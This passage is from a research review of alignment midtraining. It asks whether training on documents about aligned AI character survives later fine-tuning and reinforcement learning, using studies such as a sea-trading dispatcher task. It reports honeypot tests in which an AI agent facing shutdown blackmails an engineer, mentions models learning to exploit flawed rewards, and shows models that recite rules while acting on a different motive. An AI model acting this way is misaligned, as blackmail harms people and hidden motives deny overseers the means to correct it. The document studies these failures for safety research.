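The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45% when the documents were present throughout, and to 47% when they came only near the end. Scores on some tests fell further. Accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 85% to 74% with the documents present throughout, and MMLU fell from 53% to 47% with them present only near the end. With one training run per condition, some of this could be chance. The paper calls the losses minimal, which seems to understate them for models that start at this level.

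### When later training is about something else

The effects of training on fewer documents have faded after much less fine-tuning. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents associating AI assistants with compassion for animals. They chose this value because ordinary safety training rarely mentions it, which makes later changes easier to interpret. Their test has 26 questions on subjects such as farming and wildlife management. A judge model marks each answer on criteria such as whether it considers animals' interests and whether it offers less harmful alternatives.

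They compared the documents with a similar number of question-and-answer examples about animals, then continued training both models on unrelated instructions:

| Unrelated examples since | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

After 5,000 examples, the model trained on the documents no longer scored higher than the other model. The documents may still have had some effect, because the other model had also been trained to show concern for animals. In another comparison, where the control model was trained on documents about urban density, the animal documents made answers more compassionate towards people, and that difference was still significant after instruction tuning. Even so, the fall from 76.8% to about 50% is large for training unrelated to animals.

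Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results may conflict with *Alignment Pretraining* because of the order of training, since they added documents to a model that already followed instructions. But SFT also greatly reduced compassion in another of their experiments, which began with a base model. The amount of data is at least as plausible an explanation, since their documents came to about 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the smallest amount used in *Alignment Pretraining*. Quantity may also explain the documents' initial lead over question-and-answer training, because they supplied about 27 times as many tokens to learn from.

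In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined the same hypothesis about AI discourse. According to a later summary in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), the effects tended to disappear when post-training taught the model to reason, and more realistic tests of chat and autonomous work showed no clear improvement. *Alignment Pretraining* did not include reasoning training or reinforcement learning, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

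### When later training has the same aim

Anthropic has used such documents in its Claude models. Its constitution describes at length the character and values it wants these models to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained base models on synthetic documents about the constitution and stories of AIs that follow it, then on a small amount of ordinary chat data.

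Their main tests are honeypots, fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, the agent reads company emails, learns that it is about to be shut down, and finds evidence that the engineer responsible is having an affair. The documents and stories together reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

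To test whether the effect lasted, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model, three of them trained on the constitutional documents. They then trained all four with reinforcement learning in environments designed to teach harmlessness. The three versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, and the researchers report that the two kinds of training reinforced each other.

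This is the most realistic test of whether the effects survive reinforcement learning, but it is an easy one because the rewards favoured the same behaviour as the documents. A harder test would reward the agent for reaching its goal by any means. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards in environments that encourage it. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because it depends on Anthropic's models and training data.

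Among the models tested, those that recalled the constitution more accurately also tended to blackmail less. This is encouraging, but the models still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. A model can therefore learn the description of a character without fully behaving like it, even when no training pushes it toward different behavior.

### Fine-tuning that fits two motives

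In September 2026, Baines and colleagues built a task in which knowledge, behaviour and motive can diverge. The model plays a dispatcher who assigns crews to trading runs in an invented sea-trading world. Documents used in midtraining describe AI dispatchers with one of two motives. "Coin" dispatchers choose the crew with the lowest total quote, which maximises profit. "Charter" dispatchers follow a written procedure that never mentions cost.

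Under the Charter, a crew qualifies for a run if its skill at least equals the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it has any required specialty. The run goes to the qualified crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew with the longest time since its last assignment, then the most deferrals that quarter, then the lowest registry rank.

In one published example, a run of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. The crew Kest has skill 5 and quotes 40 coins for mobilisation, 20 per sailor per day and 65 for its specialty, or $40+20\times3\times5+65=405$ in total. The next cheapest crew, Uvara, quotes 510 but has skill 2. Kest is both the cheapest crew and the only qualified one, so following the Charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice. If Kest's mobilisation fee were 400, its quote would be 765. The Charter would still select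 Kest, while a profit-maximiser would take Uvara and save a third of the cost.

Changing the prices in this way lets the researchers create ambiguous examples, where the motives agree, and conflict examples, where they don't. Training has three steps:

1. Midtraining on Charter documents, Coin documents or, for the control model, general text only. The Charter and Coin models also had an equal amount of general text.
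2. Instruction tuning on 100 million tokens of ordinary conversations.
3. Fine-tuning on 8,192 dispatch examples, which give only the name of the assigned crew.

The test then uses new conflict cases. If all 8,192 fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, nothing in them shows which motive is right, so any difference between the models should come from midtraining. The largest model was the open 110-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air. After 190 million tokens of Charter documents, it made the Charter's choice in 90% of conflict cases, compared with 37% for the control. The Coin version chose the cheapest crew in 92%.

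The documents' effect depended on model size. They had no effect on a 4-billion-parameter model at any dose up to 50 million tokens. On the 12-billion-parameter model, 1 million tokens had no effect, but 50 million raised the Charter rate to 65%, compared with 22% for its control. More documents didn't always help. GLM-4.5-Air's rate was 89% with a billion tokens.

Midtraining had some side effects on the largest model, which refused somewhat more harmless requests and stated less consistent preferences. Its refusal of harmful requests and its MMLU score hardly changed.

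*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle. A model spec is a developer's written account of how its model should behave. Baines and colleagues, who attempted a reproduction, describe one experiment in which the fine-tuning examples favour cream cheese and the earlier documents link that preference to either affordability or America. The experiment tests whether the model then favours cheap things or American things in general.

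Documents praising American products might make a model more pro-American without any help from fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues therefore calculate an interaction,

$$\big[T(\text{documents, tuning})-T(\text{tuning only})\big]-\big[T(\text{documents only})-T(\text{neither})\big],$$

where $T$ is the strength of the trait. Suppose it is 0.70 with both, 0.50 with tuning only, 0.60 with documents only and 0.50 with neither. The documents add 0.20 when fine-tuning follows and 0.10 when it doesn't, so the interaction is 0.10. Only this part shows that the documents changed what the model learned from the examples.

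They tried both versions on six open models. Six of the 12 interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. Only Gemma and Granite were reliable in both directions, and Gemma's result for America was the marginal one. The reproduction is approximate because the original training code and some of the data are not public.

### A few conflicting examples

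Baines and colleagues then replaced 2% of the ambiguous dispatch examples with cases where the assistant violated the Charter by choosing the cheapest crew. GLM-4.5-Air's Charter rate fell from 90% to 13%.

| Model and midtraining dose | Ambiguous only: Charter-trained / control | With 2% Coin examples: Charter-trained / control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million tokens | 65% / 22% | 9% / 8% |
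| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million | 75% / 43% | 5% / 10% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million | 90% / 37% | 13% / 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 1 billion | 89% / – | 17% / – |

There were 164 conflicting examples (two per cent of 8,192), and the paper gives their total length as 45,000, 80,000 and 180,000 tokens in different places. The lowest figure looks wrong, because each example is 300 to 1,200 tokens long and one pass over 164 of them takes at least 49,000 tokens. 80,000 would fit a single pass, and 180,000 could be the count for the two passes that the model made. By any of these counts, the documents contained more than a thousand times as many tokens as the conflicting examples.

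The ratio makes the result look stranger than it is. Imagine an ideal learner that only has to decide which of the two motives produced the examples. Its odds after seeing examples $e_1,\ldots,e_n$ are

$$\frac{P(\text{Charter}\mid e_1,\ldots,e_n)}{P(\text{Coin}\mid e_1,\ldots,e_n)}=\frac{P(\text{Charter})}{P(\text{Coin})}\prod_{i=1}^n\frac{P(e_i\mid\text{Charter})}{P(e_i\mid\text{Coin})}.$$

Midtraining sets the starting odds of the Charter motive against the Coin motive. Ambiguous examples are equally likely under both motives, so no number of them changes the odds. Suppose that in a conflict case a Charter dispatcher would make the cheapest choice 10% of the time, by mistake, and a Coin dispatcher 90% of the time. Each conflict example showing the cheapest choice then divides the odds by 9. The model was trained on 164 of these examples, and seven would be enough to overcome starting odds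 of a million to one.

On this view, the Coin motive fits every fine-tuning example and the Charter fits only 98%. A model unaffected by the 164 examples would also be unaffected by 164 corrections from a developer who had put the wrong motive in the documents. Whether sensitivity to the examples is a fault depends on whether they are mistakes or corrections, and the training loss doesn't distinguish the two.

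But this argument doesn't explain the result of another mixture, in which 80% of the examples were ambiguous, 10% favoured the Charter and 10% favoured profit. The conflicting evidence cancels out, so an ideal learner would keep its starting odds, but GLM-4.5-Air lost most of the effect of midtraining. Contradictory data may teach a model that either choice is acceptable, and real post-training data probably contains such contradictions because many people write it under changing guidelines.

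The reverse test was less one-sided than the paper's summary suggests. When 2% of the examples favoured the Charter, the Coin-trained GLM-4.5-Air chose the cheapest crew in 46% of conflict cases and the Charter's crew in 38%, while the control chose the Charter's crew in 77%. So Coin midtraining still had a considerable effect, perhaps because minimising cost is a simpler rule or one more familiar from ordinary pretraining.

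Raising the price of the Charter's crew showed how the motive had changed. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the Charter-trained model kept choosing that crew as its price rose, but after the 2% Coin examples, the model chose it much less often at higher prices.

Questioning the models would not have revealed any of this. The 90% model and the 13% model did about equally well on a quiz about the Charter, recited its rules equally often when asked how they would pick a crew, and expressed similar preferences for rules over profit. Kutasov and colleagues found that knowledge of the constitution was correlated with better behaviour, but their models were trained on no examples in which the two conflicted.

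Baines and colleagues also tested opposing examples on *Model Spec Midtraining*'s honeypots, where the documents' effect survived better. They replaced a share of the fine-tuning answers with answers that violated the spec. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of misaligned behaviour was 6% when none of the answers violated the spec, 31% when 2% did, and 67% when 20% did. The rate before any of this training was also 67%. Without midtraining, the rate was 65% when just 2% of the answers violated the spec. On Qwen3-32B, the rate rose more gradually and returned to its original level only when 80% of the answers violated the spec.

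*Model Spec Midtraining* had reported greater robustness, with misalignment rising only slightly as violating answers increased. But its curve starts at about 50% misalignment with no violating answers, while the paper elsewhere gives 5% for the same conditions. Baines and colleagues measured 3% on the released model. A rate that starts at 50% has little room to rise, so the curve probably understated the damage.

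Two other papers found similar limits. According to Baines and colleagues, *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) reports benefits in several settings, but weaker ones when models have to resist active pressure or conflict after SFT. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that its documents didn't prevent emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations.

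### Rules that fine-tuning leaves out

Developers can't demonstrate every situation a model will meet, so they want the documents to cover the rest. Baines and colleagues tested this by describing all seven of the Charter's rules in the documents but leaving two out of fine-tuning: the limit of three runs a week and the tie-break on deferrals. This time, every fine-tuning example was a conflict case in which the assistant followed the Charter, so the assistant's motive was clear.

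All the models, including controls that had never read a Charter document, learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly. On the two withheld rules, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate from 19% to 53% and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The first gain is substantial, though 53% is still too low for a useful dispatcher. The second might be chance, because most results come from a single training run, and four Gemma 27B control models in the ambiguous experiments ranged from 26% to 43% even though they differed only in their amount of general text.

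About half of the Charter documents contained worked examples, in which a dispatcher applies the rules to a case and reaches a decision. These examples closely resemble fine-tuning data. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two withheld rules with general descriptions, the gains shrank. For GLM-4.5-Air, they say the gain was "reduced by a factor of 0.73", which could mean that it fell from 34 points to 9 or to 25. A separate test on Gemma 3 12B gave a clearer result. Midtraining with no worked examples of any rule raised the Charter rate after ambiguous fine-tuning from 22% to 37%, compared with 65% when the worked examples were included.

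Kutasov and colleagues emphasise the opposite weakness, that of demonstrations without reasons. Training on 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined to act unethically reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The two teams' results are compatible, since one removed the demonstrations, the other removed the reasons, and both found that training worked less well.

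Fine-tuning can also make a model follow a rule less often even when the training data never contradicts that rule. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, Python 4, and midtrained models on documents about its rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons or writing AND and OR in capitals. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that used four of the rules and left out four others. When a test called for one of the omitted rules, the largest model used it 75% of the time before this fine-tuning, 68% after 256 examples and 50% after 1,024. The smallest model's rate fell from 48% to 9%. The models often wrote working code without the omitted rule, for instance by multiplying matrices with loops instead of the new operator. If safety rules behaved the same way, fine-tuning on demonstrations of only a few could make a model follow the others less often, while the training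 appeared to succeed.

### Reinforcement learning instead of examples

SFT trains a model on given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards answers the model produces itself. Baines and colleagues compared the two on ambiguous dispatch cases. They needed a model that could already reason, so they midtrained the base version of Gemma-4-26B-A4B and added the resulting change in weights to the public, instruction-tuned version.

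After SFT, Charter midtraining raised the Charter rate by 34 points according to the paper's text, but by 20 points according to its full results (40%, versus 20% for the control). After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models mostly chose the cheapest crew. When the models could reason first, midtraining had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards.

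In its written reasoning, the Charter-trained model often used the Charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting phrases it could have seen only in midtraining, and then picked the cheapest one. The researchers couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Its starting point may also have mattered, because before any dispatch training it already chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the correct crew under the Charter (32% to 26%), and the rewards on ambiguous cases didn't discourage this.

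The result comes from one model with an unusual training procedure, and its control had fewer midtraining tokens. It still suggests that whether an effect survives SFT poorly predicts whether it will survive reinforcement learning, which makes up a growing part of post-training.

### What each study asked later training to preserve

| Study | What had to survive | Content of the later training |
|---|---|---|
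| O'Brien and colleagues | Missing knowledge of hazardous biology | The missing material itself |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | A tendency to select the aligned option | General conversations, other kinds of safety data |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | A tendency to consider animals | Unrelated instructions |
| Kutasov and colleagues | A tendency not to blackmail or sabotage | Rewards for harmlessness |
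| Baines and colleagues | A motive to follow the Charter at a cost | Ambiguous examples, then a few that favoured profit |

The evidence for lasting effects is strongest for missing knowledge, because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted deliberate fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the withheld material. Tendencies and motives are easier to change because this doesn't require teaching the model new facts. The Charter-trained model could already find the cheapest crew, so the 164 examples only had to teach it when to do so.

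There is good evidence that tendencies can outlast later training on other subjects, provided the model receives a large amount of the early training. Maini and colleagues likewise found that safety pretraining limited the damage from harmless mathematics data. There is much less evidence that tendencies survive training that opposes them. In two Qwen models, midtraining reduced the harm from such training but did not prevent it.

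The evidence is weakest for a motive that wins under pressure. The dispatch task is artificial, and Anthropic or OpenAI may have better training recipes that they haven't published. The task is also simple, with explicit rules, one correct answer and a competing motive that amounts to adding up prices. Weighing honesty against finishing a task is less clear-cut, and rewards for finished tasks may supply far more than 164 examples in favor of finishing.
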